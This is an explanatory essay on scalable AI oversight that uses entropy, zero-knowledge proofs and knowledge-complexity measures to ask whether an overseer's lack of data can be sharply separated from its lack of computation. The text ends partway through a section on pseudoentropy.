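# Missing Knowledge and Missing Computation in AI Oversight: Whether the Line Between Them Is Sharp

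## Two things an overseer can lack

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are better than their supervisors at the work in question. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) describe using limited human oversight effectively in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) describe supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". An overseer, in this literature, is the person, team or weaker AI model that must judge what a stronger AI system says or does. The overseer's verdict may be used to train the system or to decide whether a proposed action goes ahead. Neither definition gives a reason for the overseer's weakness. Two obvious candidates are that the system has data the overseer lacks, or that it has done a computation the overseer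 cannot do. These may be two different shortfalls or the same one.

Suppose an AI system gives the two prime factors of a 2,048-bit number (617 decimal digits), and the overseer has the original number on file. Or suppose the system reports a number written on a slip of paper in an envelope that only the system has opened. Or suppose it predicts whether a newly designed protein will bind to a particular target molecule. The overseer could check this by making the protein and testing it in a laboratory, but that would be very expensive.

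Every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorization, apart from the order of the factors, so the 617-digit number determines its factors. The gap here is computational, meaning that the overseer's data determine the answer but working it out takes more computation than the overseer has. With the envelope, the gap is informational, meaning that the overseer's data do not determine the answer, so no amount of computation on them would yield it. The protein case is harder to classify.

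Researchers on oversight have focused mostly on missing computation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) observes this about a family of methods that use AI to amplify human judgment. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) is a representative example, as it deals with tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, starts from a case closer to the envelope example, in which a robot or software agent has inspected a situation that its human supervisor cannot directly assess. In Tong's model the agent lacks knowledge too, because only the human knows what she wants.

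The contrast predates this work. Goldreich and Petrank (1997) begin *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity* by remarking that what a party can compute alone depends on its information and its computing power. In one of their examples, Alice has unlimited computing power and Bob does not, and she sends him the prime factors of a number they both already have. Bob gains nothing in the information-theoretic sense, but he can now do things he lacked the computing power to do before, such as extracting square roots modulo the number. If knowledge is the ability to compute, he has gained a great deal.

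### A test that separates them

Information theory supplies an exact test. Shannon entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify an outcome, for an observer with unlimited computation. If the outcome Y takes the value y with probability p(y), the entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its tosses are easier to guess. If the slip in the envelope has a whole number from 1 to 8 on it, each equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, which matches the three yes-or-no questions needed to identify the number.

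Conditional entropy, written H(Y|D), is the average entropy that remains in Y once the observer has the data D. If the overseer learns whether the number on the slip is odd or even, four candidates remain, so H(Y|D) is 2 bits.

Let Y be the answer and D the overseer's data. H(Y|D) is the uncertainty that remains about Y, averaged over the data the overseer might have received. Entropy is never negative, so this average is zero exactly when some rule f gives Y = f(D), leaving aside events of probability zero. There is an informational gap if H(Y|D) is above zero; otherwise, anything the overseer still lacks is computation. H(Y|D) is zero for the factors of the 617-digit number and 3 bits for the number in the envelope.

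A score of zero does not show how much computation it takes to apply the rule f. Formally, a computation is usually considered feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Schoolbook multiplication meets this definition because doubling the length of both numbers multiplies the work by four, from about 100 single-digit multiplications for two 10-digit numbers to about 400 for two 20-digit numbers. Trial division, the simplest way to factor a number, is not polynomial. It tries possible divisors up to the square root, which means up to 100,000 for a 10-digit number and up to 10 billion for a 20-digit one. The definition is only a rough guide to feasibility, since a running time that grows as the fiftieth power of the length is polynomial but useless in practice, and a real overseer has a limited number of hours per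 answer.

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The standard candidate is multiplying two large primes. Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633. Someone who starts from 8,633 and tries the primes in order reaches 89 on the twenty-fourth attempt. When the product is 2,048 bits long, the smaller prime may be 1,024 bits long, and trial division becomes hopeless. Much faster methods exist, but nobody has published one that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that no such method exists, or that any function is one-way. "Infeasible" here refers to typical products of large primes, since half of all whole numbers are even and so divisible by 2.

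Which computations are infeasible depends partly on the date. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors of an 896-bit number, which Weis factored with the AI model Claude on September 19, 2026. RSA Laboratories had published the number as a challenge in 2001. For twenty-five years, the factors had zero conditional entropy given the number, yet the public did not have them. According to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026), the agents also found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys for RSA, an encryption method that depends on the difficulty of factoring, but keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. Rumours of a bigger result followed within weeks, but the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had obtained an unpublished result of Anthropic's, said that it did not concern RSA (Constantin, 2026, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result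 is ‘very significant’*). The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. A system that can factor well-made 2,048-bit numbers remains hypothetical.

The answer to the factoring problem is also unusually easy to check. Weis's two primes have 135 digits each, and checking their product takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop does in an instant. An overseer can therefore check an answer that they could not have found. Not every computational gap allows such a quick check. The rules of chess and the position on the board determine whether White can force a win, but there is generally no similarly short calculation that would let an overseer confirm a bare "yes".

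Interactive proofs and debate are both meant to help a weak party judge claims of that harder sort. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a verifier to try to convince it that a statement is true. The verifier can toss coins but has only polynomial time. Under the definition that Goldreich and Petrank use, the prover can convince the verifier of true statements and will, with high probability, fail to convince it of false ones. Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the proposal as having a human judge, who decides which side has made the more compelling case.

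The definition of an interactive proof assumes that the prover and verifier start from a common input, so the statement to be proved concerns a string that both of them hold. With respect to that statement, the verifier lacks only computation. The basic description of debate does not specify whether the judge and the debaters have the same material.

### What free computation hides

H(Y|D) describes an observer with unlimited computation, which no overseer has. Suppose an overseer finds a system's encrypted activity log, and the system used a one-time pad, a random secret key as long as the message and never used again. Each encrypted bit shows only whether the message bit and the key bit differ. If they differ, the message bit may be 0 and the key bit 1, or the other way round, so the overseer is exactly as uncertain about the message as before. Now suppose the system used a public-key method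 such as RSA, and the overseer has the public key. The encrypted text and the public key together fix the message, so the conditional entropy is zero. By the test, the pad leaves an informational gap and RSA a computational one, even though in both cases the overseer can't read the log and could read it with the secret key.

The test is of little use in pure mathematics. The truth of a mathematical statement does not vary, so Y takes one value with probability 1, and H(Y) is zero before the overseer has any data. The test therefore classifies everything from a long division to a famous open problem as missing computation.

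The two shortfalls can also occur together, and then the test is misleading. Suppose someone takes the two prime factors of the 2,048-bit number, tosses a coin, and seals one of them in the envelope. An overseer with the 2,048-bit number and unlimited computation would factor it and be left with two candidates, so H(Y|D) is 1 bit. Because that is above zero, the case counts as an informational gap. But nearly all of the difficulty is in the factoring. Being able to factor the number would raise a real overseer's chance of naming the sealed prime from practically zero to one half.

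### Which data are the overseer's

The test's result also depends on whether D means the data the overseer already has, the data the overseer could obtain by spending resources, or all the data that exist.

| What counts as the overseer's data | Factoring | Envelope | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in hand | Computational gap | Informational gap | Computational gap if the file fixes the outcome; informational gap if it does not |
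| Data obtainable at a price | Computational gap, unless someone will sell the factors | No gap, if the overseer can pay to have the envelope opened | No gap, only a bill |
| All data that exist | No gap, if whoever made the number kept its factors | No gap | No gap, if anyone has run the test |

Suppose the overseer has a file with the protein's amino acid sequence and the structure of the target. The sequence encodes the key information about a protein's three-dimensional shape, according to *Structural validation and assessment of AlphaFold2 predictions for centrosomal and centriolar proteins*, and the shape largely determines what the protein will bind to. With the laws of physics and unlimited computation, the overseer could in principle simulate every atom and find out whether the protein binds to the target. On that view, the gap is computational. But binding also depends on conditions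 such as temperature and acidity. If the result depends on the acidity of the solution and the file leaves it out, that one omission makes the gap informational.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes laboratory tests of proteins that the company's models helped to design, with evidence of binding across five targets. A Chinese-language news story, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), reports that 35 of the 322 designs tested in the first round bound. An overseer who knew only that success rate would have had about half a bit of entropy about whether each design would bind. An overseer with the sequences, the test conditions and unlimited computation would have had close to zero, with the remainder due to measurement noise. Both missing data and missing computation contribute to this difference, but we can't tell from the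 counts how much each contributes.

If D includes whatever the overseer could buy, it includes the laboratory's result, so it already contains the answer and there is nothing left to compute. The remaining obstacle is the price, which neither definition includes. It can be high, especially if the overseer also wants the protein's structure. *fDETECT webserver*, which describes a tool for choosing promising proteins, puts the success rate of X-ray crystallography at between 2 and 10%, with failed attempts making up over 60% of the cost of determining structures. Those figures are some years old, but other methods also have limits. *Protein structure prediction powered by artificial intelligence* notes that nuclear magnetic resonance generally works only for proteins below about 270 amino acids, and that cryo-electron microscopy remains costly. For some proteins, the overseer could not buy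 a good structure at any price, so counting what is "obtainable at a price" adds less to what is already "in hand".

If D includes all existing data, the verdict depends on whether anyone has already tested the protein. If the developer has the result on a server, H(Y|D) is zero and looking it up takes almost no computation, so there is no gap. The same holds for the envelope, since the slip exists. This cannot be right as an account of the overseer, who still doesn't know the answer in either case. The reading does show whether there is an answer to fetch. It leaves an informational gap only where nobody has the answer and no existing data determine it, as with a coin that hasn't been tossed yet, and in such cases the AI system would not know either.

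When describing an overseer at the moment of judgment, then, it seems right to count only the data it already has. Data it could obtain with more effort or money matter for deciding what it should do next. But it is not always clear which data an overseer already has. If it has a complete copy of the AI system, for example, it is debatable whether its data include the system's latent knowledge, meaning the facts that the system's predictions depend on but its outputs do not report.

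### Three senses of "sharp"

Once someone has fixed Y, D and the probabilities, H(Y|D) is either zero or nonzero, so the line can be defined. This answers one possible doubt about whether the line is sharp. But someone has to make those choices, and the protein example shows how much the choice of D can matter.

The doubt may instead be about whether real cases fall cleanly on one side. Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes to decide whether a code change written by an AI system hides a security flaw. With a month, the reviewer could trace every path through the code, which makes the gap look computational. But the flaw may matter only if another program, which the reviewer has never seen, calls the code in a certain way, and then the reviewer also lacks knowledge. A definition can be exact even if most of the cases people care about involve both shortfalls, as the prime in the envelope does.

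The doubt may instead be about whether the two gaps need different remedies. If they do, an overseer has to know which gap is present before choosing a method. But the line between the gaps could be well defined without the remedies being different. The secret key opens the log whichever way the system encrypted it, and a laboratory test settles the question about the protein whether the file was incomplete or merely too hard to compute with. Computational gaps do not all have the same remedy either, since multiplication can confirm the factors but does not help with the chess position. The envelope provides the strongest case for separate remedies. When a system has worked something out, it can show its steps and the overseer can check some or all of them. There are no steps to check when the system has simply looked inside an envelope, so the overseer must get the envelope opened or take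 the system's word.

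## How zero-knowledge proofs define knowledge as the ability to compute

The prime factors of a 2,048-bit number have zero entropy for anyone who has the number, yet an overseer who received them could do things that were out of reach before. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff proposed a definition under which the factors count as knowledge. They also introduced interactive proofs in that paper, and wanted to measure how much a prover gives away beyond the truth of the statement. For example, a prover can point out a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. This proves that such a trip exists, but it also gives the recipient the trip itself.

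Under this definition, an interaction conveys no knowledge if the verifier could have produced a similar record alone, in polynomial time. A program called the simulator must produce this record using the statement and the verifier's program, without access to the prover. Both parties make random choices, so the definition compares the probability distribution of real records with that of simulated ones. A proof is zero-knowledge if, for true statements, no polynomial-time test can tell the two distributions apart, except with an advantage that becomes negligible as the statements get longer. A dishonest verifier may depart from the agreed procedure to try to learn more, so the definition requires a simulator for every polynomial-time strategy the verifier could follow.

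### A proof and its simulation

Haber (1987), in *The Theory of Minimum-Knowledge Protocols*, works through a proof that two graphs are isomorphic. A graph is a set of numbered points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Checking whether a renumbering works is quick, but finding one that works may be hard.

Suppose the first graph has the lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and the second has the lines 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3. The renumbering 1→2, 2→4, 3→1, 4→3 turns the first into the second. The prover has this renumbering and the verifier does not. Anyone could find it with only four points, so suppose the graphs have thousands. One round of the proof goes as follows.

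1. The prover renumbers the first graph at random and sends the resulting graph, H. If the shuffle is 1→3, 2→1, 3→4, 4→2, then H has the lines 3–1, 1–4 and 4–2.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and, depending on the result, asks how to turn either the first graph or the second into H.
3. The prover answers. For the first graph, the answer is the shuffle itself. For the second, the prover undoes the secret renumbering and then applies the shuffle, which gives 1→4, 2→3, 3→2, 4→1.
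4. The verifier checks that the answer works.

If the graphs were not isomorphic, H could match at most one of them. A dishonest prover would then fail each round with probability at least one half, and would pass all twenty rounds with probability at most about one in a million.

The simulator does not have the secret renumbering, so it tosses its own coin to pick a graph before it makes H. Suppose it picks the second graph. It shuffles that graph to make H and passes H to the verifier's program. If the program queries the second graph, the simulator returns the shuffle and adds the round to the record. If the program queries the first graph, the simulator resets the program to the start of the round and tries again with a new toss. Because the graphs are isomorphic, random shuffles of the two have exactly the same distribution, so the program cannot infer the toss from H. Its query therefore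 matches the toss half the time, and a round takes two attempts on average. The finished record has exactly the same distribution as a real one.

The order of events convinces the verifier, since the real prover had to send H before hearing the question and could not reset the verifier afterwards. A saved copy of the conversation would convince nobody else, because anyone could have forged it. Vadhan (2007) points out in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* that an ordinary written proof is different, because its reader can copy it and use it to convince others.

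### What the verifier already has

A message can convey knowledge to one recipient and none to another. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gives an example. Bob has a number n, and Alice can extract square roots modulo n. Bob picks a secret number x and sends Alice the remainder when x² is divided by n. She sends back a randomly chosen square root of that remainder modulo n.

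If n = 77 and Bob chooses x = 10, he squares it to get 100 and sends the remainder modulo 77, which is 23. The square roots of 23 modulo 77 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If Alice sends 45, Bob subtracts 10 to get 35, and the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7, a factor of n. The root 32 also gives him a factor, but 10 and 67 do not, so he factors n half the time.

Anyone could forge the two messages by picking 45 first and squaring it to get 23. But for a large n, nobody could easily forge the messages together with Bob's x. The record that the simulator must imitate therefore includes the verifier's coin tosses as well as the messages.

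In the 1989 version, the verifier may also have an extra input that the prover does not see, such as facts the verifier already knows or the history of earlier conversations. The simulator gets the same input, and its record must still look right to someone who has that input. Without this addition, Goldwasser and colleagues could not prove that a zero-knowledge protocol remains zero-knowledge when repeated. As with H(Y|D), the result depends on what the overseer starts with.

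### Amounts of knowledge

In the 1985 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues also tried to measure how much knowledge an interaction conveys. An interaction conveys at most f bits if some simulator's records are at most 1 − 2⁻ᶠ distinguishable from real ones. They illustrate this with a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could write the same conversation at home, calling would be pointless. If the reporter's version would be faithful with probability one quarter, the call may convey up to two bits.

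Goldreich and Petrank illustrate a flaw in this measure with a prover who tosses a coin and, depending on the result, either shows a path that visits every point of a network or sends nothing. A simulator that always sends nothing matches the prover half the time, so by this measure the prover conveys at most one bit, even though finding the path may be infeasible. A prover who only reports whether such a path exists also conveys at most one bit. The measure's original authors also found it inadequate and left it out of the journal version of their paper.

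Goldreich and Petrank use a series of examples to work out what a better measure should do. In these examples, Alice has unlimited computing power and Bob is limited to polynomial time. If Alice sends Bob n random bits, he receives n bits of information, the most a string of that length can carry, but no knowledge, because he could have tossed the coins himself. If she sends a string of n ones, he gains neither. If she sends the factorization of a number he already has, he gains knowledge but no information. Bob can therefore gain either one without the other, and Goldreich and Petrank treat knowledge complexity as a different measure from entropy.

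Other messages convey a little knowledge. A number is a quadratic residue modulo N if some square leaves it as the remainder when divided by N, and a non-residue if none does. When N is the product of two large primes, a quick calculation called the Jacobi symbol identifies half of all candidates as non-residues. Half of the rest are residues, but there is no known fast way to tell which without the factors of N. Suppose Alice sends Bob a non-residue from this ambiguous group. He gains something, because he had no sure way to produce one, but not much, since he could have picked a member of the group at random and been right half the time. If a non-residue let him factor N, such a guess would have given him an even chance of factoring N without her. A second non-residue would add nothing, since he can make more by multiplying the first by random squares.

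Goldreich and Petrank's example needs a correction because it specifies primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. For such primes, −1 is a non-residue in the ambiguous group, so Bob can make as many such non-residues as he likes by negating random squares, and he gains no knowledge from Alice's message. The example works with primes that leave a remainder of 1, for which no such shortcut is known.

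In another example, Bob may send Alice any quadratic residue, and she returns the last binary digit of its square root. Each answer conveys little, because he could guess the digit with an even chance of being right. But unlike the non-residues, these answers add up, and he can factor N with as many answers as it has binary digits, so 2,048 are enough for a 2,048-bit number.

### Three ways to count

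Goldreich and Petrank compare several measures of the knowledge an interaction conveys, all of which are zero for zero-knowledge interactions and no others. In the oracle measure, the simulator can ask an always-correct source yes-or-no questions, and the knowledge conveyed is the number of questions it needs to produce a faithful record in at least half of its runs. In the fraction measure, the simulator gets no help but has to produce a faithful record in only a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of its runs, and the knowledge conveyed is k bits. In the hint measure, the simulator gets a note written in advance, and the knowledge conveyed is the note's length.

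Suppose the prover in the graph proof sends twenty shuffled graphs at once and the verifier replies with twenty questions. The simulator must guess all twenty questions together, which succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. By the fraction measure, this version conveys at most 20 bits. If the number of shuffled graphs grows faster than the logarithm of their size, the simulator can no longer feasibly keep guessing until it succeeds. According to Goldreich and Petrank, this version is then unlikely to be zero-knowledge unless graph isomorphism is easy.

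The oracle and fraction measures are nearly equal, with the oracle measure at most 1 below the fraction measure and at most 4 above it. If a simulator needs k answers from an oracle, another simulator can guess them all correctly with probability 2⁻ᵏ. At least half of the runs with correct guesses produce a record, which accounts for the one extra bit. Conversely, if a simulator is right in a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of its runs, it can list 2ᵏ − 1 random runs and ask the oracle which is the first good one. The answer takes k bits, and the chance that the list has no good run is at most one half. For large k the list is too long to write out, so Goldreich and Petrank use one that a short formula generates, which requires up to four more questions.

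The choice of measure still matters in some cases. Suppose Alice sends a 1,000-bit secret in one conversation out of 2,000 and nothing in the rest. A simulator needs an average of half a question per conversation. But for a suitably chosen secret, the oracle measure is above 987 bits, by a formula that Goldreich and Petrank prove.

The hint measure can be far larger than the others. In the protocol that shows this, Bob sends Alice a random string of n bits, and she returns a single bit, which she looks up in a table with an entry for every possible string. One question to an oracle can replace Alice's answer, but a hint would have to cover most of the table because it is written before Bob draws his string.

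The proof works by counting. A table with 2ⁿ one-bit entries can take 2 to the power 2ⁿ forms. Each possible hint leads the simulator to one set of guesses. A set of guesses is close to a table if it is wrong on less than a sixth of the entries, and each set is close to only a small share of the possible tables. If the hint has fewer than 2ⁿ/10 bits, there are not enough hints to get close to every table, so Alice can use a table that they all miss. With n = 100, even a hint of 10²⁹ bits would be too short. Goldreich and Petrank reject the hint measure partly because, under that measure, a single bit from Alice can count as more than one bit of knowledge. In oversight, a briefing written in advance may not replace a trusted source who can answer one question later.

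By the entropy test, whether Bob lacks data or computation depends on how the table was made. Goldreich and Petrank construct it by a definite procedure that defeats every possible simulator in turn. An observer with unlimited computation could repeat the procedure and recover the table, so Bob's gap is computational. If Alice had instead filled the table by tossing coins, the gap would be informational, but the same counting argument would hold for nearly every table she could have produced. Bob would need the same help from her in either case and could not tell which kind of table she had.

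### Where a hidden fact comes in

In the 1985 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues contrast their approach with an older one in which all participants have unlimited computing power and knowledge concerns an event that only some of them witnessed, such as a coin toss. In their approach, participants have limited computing power and gain knowledge about objects available to all of them. They compare this to physics, where scientists have bounded resources and nature is a "public input". The comparison leaves out the cost of experiments, which are needed because even if nature is open to everyone, no one has a record of how an untested protein behaves.

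The envelope from the previous section does not fit this definition as it stands. Suppose Alice opens the envelope and tells Bob the number on the slip, which is from 1 to 8. A simulator can produce a message with exactly the same distribution by rolling an eight-sided die, so by the definition Bob has gained no knowledge, even though the simulated number usually differs from the one on the slip.

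The definition has to include the slip to capture what Bob gains. Haber allows each party a private input and lets the simulator make one query to an oracle, which returns the value Bob is supposed to receive from the protocol. A protocol is minimum-knowledge if the simulator can forge the rest of the conversation from that value and Bob's own input. If the slip is Alice's private input, the forgery must be right for every number that could be on it. If Bob is supposed to learn only whether the number is odd, the oracle returns only that, and a protocol that also revealed whether the number was above 4 would fail the test.

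Haber notes that the query adds nothing if Bob could feasibly compute the value from his own input. So the query is useful when Bob's data do not determine the value, or when they do but the computation is too long. The definition covers both cases in the same place and with the same remedy.

The fraction measure can then score the hidden number. The die matches the slip one time in eight, or 2⁻³, so Alice's message conveys 3 bits of knowledge, which equals its entropy. The measure also improves on entropy for the prime sealed in the envelope, where entropy gave only 1 bit.

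| What Alice tells Bob | Entropy, in bits | Knowledge, if Bob has polynomial time | Knowledge, if Bob has unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| n random bits, unrelated to anything else | n | 0 | 0 |
| The factors of a 2,048-bit number that Bob has | 0 | At most about 1,024 bits | 0 |
| The number on the slip | 3 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| One of the two factors, chosen by a coin toss | 1 | At most about 1,024 bits | 1 bit |

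The figure of 1,024 assumes two primes of equal length. It is an upper bound because Alice needs to send only one prime, and Bob can divide to get the other. The true figure depends on how much of a prime Bob needs to work out the rest. If factoring is infeasible, it must grow faster than the logarithm of the number's length. Otherwise Bob could keep guessing what Alice would send, check each guess by division, and find the factors in polynomial time.

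One measure can therefore cover both missing data and missing computation, but they are still different. Removing the simulator's time limit, as in the last column, separates them. Any help the simulator still needs is due to missing data, and the help it no longer needs was due to missing computation.

In the encrypted log example from the previous section, the one-time pad and RSA also differ in whether Bob can check that a key Alice sends him is the real one, which the totals don't reflect. If the system encrypted the log with a one-time pad, a forger who knows what such logs look like can write a false one, compare it bit by bit with the encrypted text and calculate a key that produces it. Bob has nothing that would expose the forgery. With RSA, Bob can test the key by encrypting a message of his own with the public key and seeing whether Alice's key recovers it. Bob can check a hidden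 fact only if he has data correlated with it closely enough to rule out the alternatives.

### What it means for a machine to know something

So far "knowledge" has been something that a message conveys, but some protocols also require one party to show that it has knowledge. Vadhan describes a proof that two graphs are not isomorphic, in which the verifier secretly picks one of them, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which it was. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover that can tell them apart always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, no prover can do better than guess. An honest verifier learns nothing from the answers, because it already knows which graph it shuffled. But a dishonest verifier could send a third graph and find out which of the two it matches. In Haber's version, the verifier must first prove that it knows which of the two graphs its own came from.

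It is not obvious when a program knows something. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a machine that picks two primes at random, multiplies them, erases them and outputs the product. In a narrow sense, the machine knew the factors if it had them written down at some point. In a broader sense, it knew them if an outside observer who monitored each of its states could efficiently output them. They prefer a still broader definition, in which the machine knew the factors if another efficient program can use it to compute them, for instance by running it more than once with altered contents on its tapes. The other program is now called an extractor. Bellare and Goldreich (1993) later treated proofs of knowledge comprehensively, aiming for definitions that work in the intended applications.

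The graph isomorphism proof has a simple extractor. It lets the prover send H, asks about the first graph and records the answer, which in the example was 1→3, 2→1, 3→4, 4→2. It then resets the prover to the moment after it sent H and asks about the second graph, which gives 1→4, 2→3, 3→2, 4→1. Applying the first answer and then the reverse of the second takes 1 to 3 and then to 2, and 2 to 1 and then to 4. The full result is the secret renumbering, 1→2, 2→4, 3→1, 4→3. Anyone who can reset the prover can extract the secret this way, but a verifier in a live conversation cannot reset it. This is how the proof can show that the prover knows the renumbering without conveying any knowledge of it.

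The prover does not have to answer every question correctly. If it succeeds more than half the time, it must be able to answer both questions for some H, though the extractor may need many runs to find such an H. A prover that succeeds exactly half the time may be guessing, so there may be nothing to extract.

The extractor recovers the renumbering in the same two steps whether the prover searched for it or received it from whoever made the graphs. Vadhan notes that a useful prover must have some advantage over the verifier, and that theorists usually either allow it unlimited computation or give it a witness, a piece of data that makes the statement easy to check. In the graph proof, the witness is the secret renumbering.

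A developer can copy a trained model, restart it from the same state and control all its inputs, which is the access an extractor needs. By the broad definition, the model knows the answer to a question if an efficient program with this access can output the answer. Monitoring the machine's states would correspond to reading the model's internal activations, and using the machine would correspond to running the model on altered inputs and combining the results.

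This definition is meaningful for a model only if the same extractor works for a large family of questions, just as the graph extractor works for every pair of graphs. For any single fact, there is always an efficient program that outputs it, because the fact can be written into the program. The extractor must also do better with the model than without it. If it can solve the problem alone, we learn nothing about the model from its success.

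The graph extractor also relies on the protocol's design, which guarantees that two correct answers about the same H combine into the secret. Ordinary training provides no such guarantee. A model may predict sensor readings well because it represents what happened in a room, yet there may be no known way to combine its outputs into a plain statement of what happened. Even if some program output such a statement, the overseer might have nothing to check it against, whereas a proposed renumbering takes moments to check.

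### Hardness assumptions and long inputs

The claim that the graph isomorphism proof conveys no knowledge does not depend on any unproved assumption, because the simulator works however hard the problem is. But Haber notes that if graph isomorphism has a polynomial-time algorithm, the claim is true only vacuously, since the verifier could have settled the question without a prover. Likewise, if factoring took polynomial time, neither Alice's factorization nor her digits of square roots would convey any knowledge.

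More general results need an assumption. Goldreich explains in *Zero-Knowledge* that if one-way functions exist, every statement with a short, easily checked proof also has a zero-knowledge proof. Vadhan (2005) says in *An Unconditional Study of Computational Zero Knowledge* that most research on the subject relied on that assumption, and proves several general theorems without it. Goldreich and Petrank point out a stronger result under the same assumption, that every statement with an interactive proof has one that conveys no knowledge, if the tests that compare real and simulated records are limited to polynomial time. So a system might convince an overseer that the result of a long computation is correct without making the overseer better able to do such computations.

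The definitions are also asymptotic, meaning they concern what happens as inputs grow without limit. They don't measure the knowledge in a message about one particular number. Goldreich and Petrank's examples were therefore unaffected when Weis published the factors of the 896-bit challenge number in September 2026. A simulator could always have had those two primes written into its program, and it would still have failed on longer numbers. Only a fast method for factoring large numbers in general would change the examples.

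For an actual overseer, who has a fixed amount of computing time, the publication did make a difference. The day before, a message with the two primes would have given the overseer something they could not compute, and the day after, they could look it up. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that their definitions would work with any time bound, and that they chose polynomial time partly for simplicity. But under a fixed limit, even the graph proof could give the verifier something it had no time to produce alone. The proof's simulator needs two attempts per round on average, so it takes about twice as long as the conversation it imitates. Doubling a polynomial running time leaves it polynomial, but a verifier with just enough time for the conversation would not have enough to simulate it.

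## Measuring information for an observer with limited computation

Shannon entropy describes an ideal reasoner, who learns nothing from a proof or a long calculation. In *Fact-Free Learning*, Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues (2005) similarly observe that a perfectly rational Bayesian, who changes probabilities only by applying Bayes's rule to new evidence, cannot change an opinion without new information. Yet people do learn from mathematical proofs, even though a proof contains no new facts.

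The traditional view of deduction holds that the conclusion of a valid argument adds nothing to the premises. This view has the same difficulty. Floridi and D'Agostino point out in *The enduring scandal of deduction* (2009) that it fits badly with what logicians know about computation. No program can decide, for every argument in first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether the conclusion follows. A program can decide this for every argument in the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not", but probably not always in a feasible time.

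### Learning without new facts

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka replied by distinguishing two amounts of information in the same statement, an idea that goes back to his *Surface Information and Depth Information* (1970). In logical semantics, a statement is more informative the more possibilities it excludes. But in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, Hintikka (2005) notes that some of the possibilities a statement seems to leave open are not real, and that we need inference to discover this.

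The statement that a library is either closed or has a catalogue listing exactly those catalogues that do not list themselves appears to leave two possibilities. The second is impossible, because the catalogue would have to list itself if and only if it did not, so the library must be closed. The statement's surface information is calculated as if such a catalogue could exist. Its depth information excludes that possibility and is therefore greater. Reasoning can increase surface information, but depth information is the same for all logically equivalent statements.

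Hintikka regards both as factual information, since both influence what an agent decides. He saw no interesting way to assign weights to merely apparent possibilities, so he suggested measuring surface information by how difficult it is to eliminate them. His original account concerned inferences that bring new individuals into the argument, and it assigned no information to inferences that use only "and", "or" and "not". Floridi and D'Agostino propose a hierarchy of logics for those inferences. Each level is decidable in polynomial time, but higher levels require more computation.

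Aragones and colleagues start from a conversation instead. Ann thinks Russia is dangerous and might start a war against a Western country. Bob asks for examples of wars between two democracies. She offers the War of 1812 between England and the United States, he excludes colonial wars, and she concedes that Russia may not be so dangerous. Bob has pointed out a regularity in what she already knew, without telling her anything new about any war. She had missed it because she sorted wars by date and place, never by type of government.

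People can also miss a regularity when they have all the right categories. An economist who wants the best 13 explanatory variables out of 100 has about 7 × 10¹⁵ sets to try, which would take more than twenty-two years at 10 million regressions a second. There is probably no good shortcut. Aragones and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some set of at most k variables explains at least a given share of the variation in the data. A proposed set is quick to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one, and such a method would also solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

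The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, exact cover, into a regression. Exact cover is the problem of deciding, given a set and a list of its subsets, whether some of the subsets together contain every element exactly once. For the set {1, 2, 3} and the subsets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3}, the subsets {1, 2} and {3} are a solution. The regression's table has a row for each element and two columns for each subset. One column marks the subset's elements, and the other is blank in those rows. Extra rows force a perfect regression to use at least one column from each pair, and the limit on variables prevents it from using both. Since the value to predict is 1 for every element, the regression fits perfectly only if the chosen subsets cover each element exactly once. Anyone who could quickly find the best regression could therefore quickly solve exact cover.

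The theorem concerns the hardest tables, and Aragones and colleagues leave open how close a fast method could come to the best regression. But it gives a reason why two people with the same data can reasonably disagree, and why one can change the other's mind by pointing out a regularity. Like a pair of prime factors, a regularity is easy to check once someone has found it.

Some economists keep the Bayesian framework by treating the result of an unfinished computation like any other unobserved fact. Ann would give some probability to the claim that democracies seldom fight each other, go through the wars she remembers, and update on the result as she would on new evidence.

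### Pseudoentropy

Cryptographers needed a way to measure this kind of uncertainty. A talk abstract on Carmin.tv (2016) gives two examples where entropy is misleading. Both use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint made with a one-way function. Few passwords match a given hash, so the entropy is low once an observer has seen it, yet the hash should be of little help in guessing the password. With the hash of a long document, the entropy is high because many documents would match, but the observer can be fairly sure that the sender knows at most one of them.

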